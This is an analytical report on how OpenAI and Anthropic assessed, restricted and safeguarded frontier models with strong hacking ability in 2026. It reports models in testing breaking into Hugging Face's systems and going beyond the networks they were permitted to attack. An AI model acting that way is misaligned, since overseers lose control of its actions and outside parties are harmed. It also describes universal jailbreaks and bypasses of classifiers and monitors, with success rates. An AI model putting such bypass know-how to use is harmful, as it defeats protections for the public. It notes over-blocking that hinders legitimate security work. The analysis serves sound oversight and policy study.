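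OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help with ordinary security work but refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing login details. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second monitor rated how dangerous they were. The system could send risky requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI also tracked suspicious activity by account, had people review some cases, and could restrict or ban users. It launched the model in its own products first and delayed access through its API, the service that lets other companies build a model into their software.

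On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 88.8% of the model responses it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct, so about three in four alarms were false. The share of false alarms could be lower or higher in ordinary use, because harmless requests are usually easier to recognise but also far more common. OpenAI chose to accept false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests, but acknowledged that the extra reviews could delay the discovery of real attackers.

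Testers also spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards on many different requests, and found six that worked completely. OpenAI took this as evidence that defeating the monitor required a lot of effort, but AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on 78% of the test requests with up to 200 attempts at each. That many attempts might draw attention to a real user's account, and OpenAI relied on that kind of detection to catch people who got past the monitor.

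On the day of the release, OpenAI also started its first trusted access programme. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted to know who was asking, because the same request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker.

The programme was less restrictive than its name suggests. Anyone logged in to a suitable account had the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, and only people who frequently used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, users whose requests were being sent to GPT-5.2 could join the programme to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies could apply for a whole team. Security researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only tier. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

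Checking users' identities makes them easier to trace but doesn't show what they intend to do. OpenAI acknowledged that an attacker might pass its vetting, or return under a new identity after a ban. Someone could also split an attack into harmless-looking steps, as GTG-1002 did. In April 2026, OpenAI added more tiers and gave users in the highest ones a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

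### The complaint under California's SB 53

None of these measures dealt with the risk that a model might act without authorisation inside OpenAI. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported five days after the release that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards against this risk. If the group was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026.

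According to the official digest on CalMatters, SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and prominently publish a framework for its most advanced models. MultiState (2025) puts the revenue threshold at $500 million. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The company must follow its framework and may not make misleading statements about compliance. It must also update the framework every year and report its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025). Developers have a lot of freedom to choose their safeguards, but they can be fined, possibly millions of dollars, for breaking the rules they have chosen.

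The disputed clause is in the Preparedness Framework's table of thresholds. OpenAI requires a High cyber model to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment". It attaches no condition to this requirement. But in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI writes that a model might bypass the company's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

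The Midas Project argued that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed the additional safeguards. OpenAI replied that only a model with long-range autonomy needed them, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The company called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

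The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the list of safeguards contains no exception. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reads the clause the same way, but qualifies this with "probably". OpenAI's reading is still possible, because the safeguards are meant to address the risk in the next column, which does include the condition.

Even on OpenAI's interpretation, its reasoning was inconsistent. It applied cyber safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, but it omitted safeguards for long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model was capable of it. OpenAI admitted that it lacked robust tests for autonomy and relied on substitutes. The two abilities also overlap. OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole cyber operations, and a model that did this without human direction would come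 very close to meeting OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy.

The framework allows a developer to address the misalignment risk by showing that a model lacks autonomy. OpenAI could have made that case in a formal safeguards report if its evidence had been good enough. It was already monitoring internal use of the model, but only after the model had acted, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for such a report.

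California's Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome has become public. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing. The break-in did not trigger any duty to disclose it.

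## The withholding of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and withheld it from general release largely because of its hacking ability. It gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June, Anthropic released a successor to the public with strong safeguards, but three days later it took that model offline for about 18 days because of a US government order. There is good evidence that Mythos Preview wrote exploits far better than Anthropic's earlier models. It is harder to tell how much the restriction protected anyone, because by late May developers had fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

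### A decision outside Anthropic's own policy

Early in training, Anthropic expected Claude Mythos Preview to be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, and an early version became available internally on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers worried less about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into exploits and combine the exploits into complete attacks.

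Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026). The policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company's summary of its assessment under the policy covers four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developer's intentions, and the automation of research. Anthropic restricted the model even though it judged that catastrophic risks remained low.

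This made the decision hard to predict. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it applied a threshold that had been public for months. Anthropic's policy didn't indicate how much hacking ability would lead the company to withhold a model, or what would later persuade it to release one. Anthropic said it first needed better safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs, but set no public test for when they would be good enough. Discretion let the company respond to a danger that its policy didn't require it to act on, but would also have let it release the model. A competitor with the same results could have released its model without breaking any promise of this kind.

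Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changes its analysis of risk. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, an online forum post, argues that the company did not do so when required.

### The evidence on exploits

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented Anthropic's main technical results on the day of the announcement. The table combines these results with figures from the system card.

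| Test | Attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for known Firefox flaws | Several hundred for Opus 4.6; 250 for Mythos Preview | 2 successes | 181 successes |
| Taking full control of open-source programs | One at each of about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | One at each of 1,507 tasks | 67% | 83% |

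The Firefox test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since fixed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes and five attempts per group to produce a working exploit. If the 181 successes all came from those 250 trials, the success rate was 72%. The model gained partial control in another 29 trials.

The size of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is convincing, but almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes relied on the same two flaws. They mostly show that it could exploit those two reliably. Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both tests, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. Anthropic had also removed the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so an attacker would have needed more than these exploits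 to take over a real user's machine.

The test on open-source programs is closer to real conditions because the ten programs were fully up to date. The model succeeded at only about one entry point in 700, but the attempts were probably cheap. In a separate search for flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. At that price per run, each of the ten successes would have cost less than $14,000, though the comparison is rough because the two searches worked differently.

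The gain on CyberGym was much smaller. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a capture-the-flag benchmark, in each of ten attempts, so that test could not measure further gains. A developer that looked only at these two benchmarks would have seen much less reason to withhold the model.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. That would be a large uplift, but they don't say how many attempts failed, and Anthropic's engineers are not typical novices.

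### What outsiders could confirm

Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-days of high or critical severity. Outsiders could check very few of them in April because more than 99% were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document so that substituting a different document later is practically impossible. It promised to release those documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. A hash can prove that Anthropic had the document when it published the hash, but not that the document described a real vulnerability.

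Anthropic also hired security contractors to check the model's reports. They reviewed 198 and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level in 98%. Anthropic sent them the reports that seemed most severe first, so these rates may not apply to the thousands that nobody had reviewed.

By late May, the severity ratings looked less accurate. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports 6,202 suspected high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Further checks had confirmed 1,726 as real, but only 1,094 of those (63%) as high or critical. The model was still finding many real flaws, but its initial count overstated how many were dangerous.

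Some evidence came from outside Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, used OpenBSD's public records to trace one of the flaws. He found a repair dated 25 March 2026 to code that was 27 years old, the age Anthropic had claimed. The flaw would have let an attacker crash a computer remotely but not take control of it.

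External testers found that an early version could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks, which fits its results on AISI's The Last Ones. It failed to complete a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new exploits in a well-configured, up-to-date isolated environment. These results suggest a large advance over earlier models, but they don't show that the model could break into every organisation.

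Some critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Willison granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was justified here. He quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who had recently seen AI-generated security reports go from mostly worthless to often good. Their experience was with AI tools in general, so it makes Anthropic's claims more plausible but does not confirm how much better Mythos Preview was. The OpenBSD repair and the external tests are stronger evidence that Anthropic did not exaggerate the danger, even if it welcomed the publicity.

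### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. MeriTalk lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to donate $4 million to open-source security groups.

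Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as looking for flaws in code or testing whether they could break into a system. Classifiers monitored three kinds of activity:

- work that is almost never harmless, such as creating a computer worm;
- work with some legitimate uses but a high potential for damage, such as writing exploits; and
- work that is usually legitimate, such as searching for vulnerabilities.

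The classifiers did not block any of these, because blocking would have hindered defenders. Protection against misuse therefore depended mainly on choosing trustworthy partners and keeping everyone else out. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors. A small group of approved users is easier to supervise than the public, but each partner and supplier adds another way for outsiders to gain access.

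On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members came from more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before receiving access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

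In the same post, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Counting from June, that gave defenders until sometime between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, though with safeguards.

### More discoveries than repairs

Anthropic and its first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Accounts differ on how that total relates to the open-source findings. The Hacker News (2026) includes the 6,202 suspected flaws in it, while a statement from Anthropic quoted on longform.social describes the open-source findings as additional to those made for partners.

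Developers had repaired far fewer flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's count for the same date. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs (6%). For high- and critical-severity flaws, longform.social gives 75 repairs out of 530 (14%). If those 530 are among the 1,596, developers had repaired only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%), so they were probably repairing the most dangerous flaws first.

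The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also divided the 97 repairs by all 10,000 discoveries and got less than 1%. This is misleading because the dashboard counts repairs only in open-source projects, while partners were also searching their own products. The small technology site devtake reports that Firefox 150 alone contained repairs for 271 flaws found with the model. If that is right, the dashboard omits most of the repairs.

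For open-source software, though, the delay was serious. If developers made all 97 repairs in the 45 days between the announcement and 22 May, they would need another 23 months at that pace to repair the remaining 1,499, about twice the longest estimate of the head start. The pace would probably improve, since many of the reports were new, but Anthropic also had more flaws to report.

Sending reports faster would not have solved the problem. Maintainers already faced a flood of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design fixes. Anthropic accepted that verifying, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the main constraint. It said many partners were using the model to write patches, and that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

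A patch can create a risk by showing attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn published information about known flaws into working exploits without human help, in one case in under a day for less than $2,000. Just Security notes that organisations often take weeks or months to install patches. In the past, attackers exploited only about 5–6% of discovered vulnerabilities, so most of the backlog might never have led to an attack. But that figure comes from a time when writing an exploit usually took an expert much longer.

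Anthropic expects AI models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. It compares them to fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it crash. Experts once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but they became a standard defensive tool. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how long the dangerous period will last, which a developer needs to know when deciding how long to withhold a model.

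### The public release of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted Glasswing partners. Both have the same parameters, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers for risky subjects. When these detect a cybersecurity request, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two configurations reports that Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept passing the work to that model. Anthropic had therefore decided that its safeguards could keep the underlying ability from the public, not that the ability was safe to release. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told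 Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 because it felt more confident in the safeguards.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release of such abilities. Fable 5 came out seven days later. Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, and internal teams, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards.

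Anthropic may have meant on 2 June that its safeguards were not yet precise enough. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, and blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers should still reach only harmless material. The extra blocking hinders programmers and security staff whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

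The general release also made the model cheaper to use. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) lists both configurations at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The lower price would also have made attacks cheaper for anyone who could get past the safeguards.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

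On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either configuration, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts. The order used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. It also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both configurations for everyone.

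The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile groups could bypass the safeguards. He also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and the company had resisted.

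Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the bypass was narrow. It later tested the case with the exploit on eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. These results suggest that the bypass added very little risk, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

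The government had some reason for concern. A successful bypass shows only the minimum that people can get past a safeguard, and the same method might have worked on more dangerous requests. A short pause could have given testers time to find out. But banning foreign nationals was a poor way to achieve this, since an American criminal could use the bypass just as well. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had access without those safeguards. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases, because every existing safeguard has some narrow weakness.

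Negotiations and a technical change ended the suspension. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during routine programming. Anthropic says CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

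Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and faster warnings about serious weaknesses in their safeguards. To make future disputes easier to settle, it began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way of rating such weaknesses. Its proposal has four criteria:

- how much a bypass adds to what a user can do with existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
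- how much work is needed to turn it into an attack; and
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

The bypass Amazon found would probably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models gave the same help. A common scale would let the developer and the government describe the problem in the same way, but it would not determine how high a score should lead to a suspension.

### Who has access and who decides

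The arrangements that Anthropic restored in July divide users according to how much it trusts them with cyber abilities.

| Access | Who can use it | Cyber abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | Classifiers block risky requests, and Opus 4.8 usually answers instead |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals who apply and gain approval | Permission for specific defensive work; Anthropic planned to extend this to Mythos-level abilities |
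| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected Glasswing partners | Cyber safeguards lifted |

Critics objected that a private company was choosing whom to protect. Just Security pointed out that schools, hospitals and utilities with small budgets were among those left out, and that European governments wanted to know why an American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Organisations without access might move to services run by the few large companies that had it, which would further concentrate responsibility for security.

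Anthropic's choice of partners is sensible because when a company repairs software that millions of people use, all of them can benefit without access to the model. But this doesn't help a hospital whose own network is badly configured, or one that depends on old software nobody maintains. Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It responded by adding infrastructure providers and foreign partners, and by offering Claude Security, a product that uses its public models to look for flaws and suggest repairs.

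Anthropic also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. The June order did not follow such a process, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it an escalation in the use of export controls. The order gave an elected government some control over who could use the strongest version, but this did not help America's allies. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies received access to Mythos 5 in late June, while Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over access for its foreign partners at the end of the month.

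## The release of GPT-6 Astra at the highest risk level

Two months after Anthropic restored Fable 5, OpenAI faced a similar choice, but it had a published threshold to guide it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the highest risk level, for cyber. It released the model two days later. There is strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. The release decision depended on whether OpenAI's safeguards could prevent attackers from using that ability and keep the model within its instructions. The evidence on both is weaker. By mid-November, OpenAI had shelved one successor, limited another model to vetted users and released a third widely.

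### From "cannot rule out" to release

In early August, a few days of internal tests showed large gains in Astra's programming and hacking abilities. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from those results and its experts' assessments that it could not rule out the Critical risk level, and announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also planned to do more testing before any release and to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

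Some of the decisions that followed concerned reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
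| 28 August | No new public rating | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Critical | Judged the safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Released Astra with its most advanced cyber functions restricted |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. At that point the rating was a precaution, like the one for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Unlike with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI later determined whether Astra met the threshold, 25 days after raising the question.

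OpenAI restarted its large training run four days before it announced the Critical rating. The restart did not necessarily breach the company's framework, which allows further development of a Critical model once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but only OpenAI judged whether its safeguards were adequate.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new set of tests. The company had retired the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, which it had used to rate GPT-5.3-Codex, because models were scoring close to the maximum on them.

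Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is the best-known result. The benchmark tests models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and awarded full credit if any attempt let the model run code of its own choosing. A model that succeeded in only 56% of its attempts at each flaw would therefore have about an even chance of scoring 100%.

OpenAI suspected contamination partly because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. Remembering an old flaw helps an attacker only if the target hasn't installed the fix, so this success is poor evidence that Astra could attack an up-to-date browser.

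The replacement test used 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. It could not have memorised unpublished flaws, so these discoveries are better evidence of skill than the perfect score, though they concern only one piece of software.

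Other tests covered more kinds of software. ExploitGym has 869 known flaws, including 186 in the Linux kernel, and gives no credit for partial progress or for exploiting a flaw other than the assigned one. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%, far below its ExploitBench score. In SRE-Bench, the model must work out how programs function without seeing their source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested the models on software similar to what it uses to contain its own models. Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days.

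The expert-led assessments came closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional agents working on parts of the task).

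After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The specialists then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. An automated test might have accepted the first attack as complete, which is a good reason to have experts check the results.

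Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system within 12 hours. An attacker would already need access to the machine to use this exploit. Together, the two assessments show that Astra could do the work of a skilled exploit developer without human guidance, but not that it could do so in "many" critical systems, as the definition requires. OpenAI has not said how many would be enough. The rating therefore involved some judgment, though the V8 discoveries and AISI's later results on Zero Energy support it.

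### Irregular's results and the hardest targets

Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving current software and hardware. Nobody has planted flaws in these products, so the model may have to discover one. Astra solved 86 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
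| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they were not very accurate, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. There were only seven elite challenges, so Astra's failure to solve any of them does not establish that the hardest targets are far beyond it. A model with a 41% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven 2.5% of the time.

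Astra's discoveries varied in seriousness. In a widely used database system, it found a flaw that would let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. On a phone, it found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to also change or delete them. It also exploited a browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape it.

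Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and operating system. The two companies used different targets and set-ups. OpenAI's assessment used many subagents and more than a day of work, which may have drawn out more of the model's ability. However, OpenAI withheld the products' names while their makers fixed the flaws, so outsiders could not check its result at the time of release.

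Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems". On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of attacks in several stages, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for its predecessor. Irregular estimated that, at the same price per token, each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular is an outside evaluator, but it did this work with OpenAI and depended on the company for access.

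### Why OpenAI could release a Critical model

OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a model rated Critical if it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, it could no longer decide whether to release the model based on hacking test scores alone. It also needed to know how much of Astra's hacking ability an attacker could access, and whether Astra might cause harm without being asked.

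OpenAI planned its safeguards around three disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack that disrupts industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in that costs the international financial system billions of dollars. It considered both well-funded attackers and smaller groups. The focus on disasters follows from the framework's definition of severe harm, but safeguards that make such disasters unlikely could still allow many smaller crimes.

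OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on the safeguards, reasonably leaving out details that could help attackers. But it did not quantify "sufficiently", so outsiders can't tell how much remaining risk it accepted.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in its cyber jailbreak tests (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9–64.1%). The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

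These requests were unusually difficult because OpenAI used other models to write prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. It then gave the same fixed set to each model. The models would probably refuse plain requests for harmful exploits more often. But attackers can also adapt their prompts to Astra, which a fixed set does not test. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training.

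If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.915^*n*

An attacker would then have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 90% chance in 26. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would exceed 90% after five attempts. By this calculation, Astra's better refusals would delay a persistent attacker but not stop one.

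Real attempts are not independent. Astra may always refuse most of the prompts and always answer a few. In that case, someone could try hundreds of times and fail, but anyone who found a working method could use it repeatedly and share it. OpenAI also tested attackers that adjusted their approach during a conversation, and counted a defence as successful only if every attempt failed. Astra did better than earlier models on this harder test.

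Refusals are only the first layer of protection, and OpenAI measured the 91.5% with its other safeguards off. The released product also has classifiers, a second monitor and account restrictions like those for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some classifiers detect patterns in the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a further check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from an account that looks risky.

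These layers could help against a hypothetical attacker who needs five disallowed answers and keeps asking until each one gets through.

| Safeguards | Chance per request | Average number of requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 8.5% | 59 |
| Refusals and a classifier that stops 90% of the remaining answers | 0.85% | 588 |
| The same, but the classifier stops only half because the same trick fools both | 4.25% | 118 |

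The last row matters because layers that share a weakness give much less protection than their separate scores suggest. But even with refusals alone, the attacker makes about 54 failed requests, and OpenAI can look for that pattern. If OpenAI banned the account after 20 requests, the attacker would have about a 2% chance of getting all five answers before the ban. The attacker could get around the ban by dividing the work between several accounts or stealing a trusted user's account. OpenAI lists both risks in its threat model.

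Four private companies tried to find jailbreaks that worked broadly and left Astra's hacking skill intact. They found none, despite having more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user would. OpenAI's own automated searches found new methods that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. These searches used at least 200,000 processor-hours, so the methods were probably hard to find. More may remain, and OpenAI thinks any model of this kind will probably have some.

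### The Daybreak access tiers

OpenAI now also calls its trusted access programme Daybreak. The main tier for defenders, Daybreak Blue, allows work that Astra's standard safeguards mostly block. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow in phases.

| Task | Astra with standard access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
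|---|---|---|
| Writing a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test an organisation's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Finding, analysing and repairing flaws | Not reported | 100% |
| A broader set of advanced cyber requests | Not reported | 3.5% |

The figures are the share of tasks that Astra completed. They show that the broad release of Astra did not make its most dangerous skills broadly available. But the tests measured whether defenders could get useful work done and did not include attempts to trick the model, so the figures don't measure how hard it would be to get those skills with standard access.

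OpenAI deliberately removes most of the protection against exploit writing for Daybreak Blue users, so it has to rely more on vetting, monitoring and account security. Organisations can apply for their teams, while individuals must verify their identity and turn on stronger account protection. OpenAI also restricts access for high-risk organisations and places. The 3.5% figure suggests that a stolen Daybreak Blue account would still not unlock everything, but it would be much more useful to an attacker than an ordinary account.

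### Test breaches and training pauses

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. A separate AISI evaluation gave models live internet access, and OpenAI reports 19 events in which they went beyond the networks they had permission to attack. Two of these events involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

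These incidents showed that eliciting a model's full abilities by switching off its safeguards and giving it powerful tools also makes an unauthorised attack more likely and more effective. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but those safeguards could not protect anyone during a test that ran without them.

Decisions about training and internal use therefore needed their own evidence. After the breach, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. OpenAI used the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen its research environments and test them by attacking them. Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts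 of its development over safety.

OpenAI also set new conditions for continuing work involving Astra. The work needed the strictest isolation from the internet and from other internal networks. A new version had to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it as a programming agent, and only a restricted group had access at first. Automated monitors had to examine everything Astra did with tools, including during training. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

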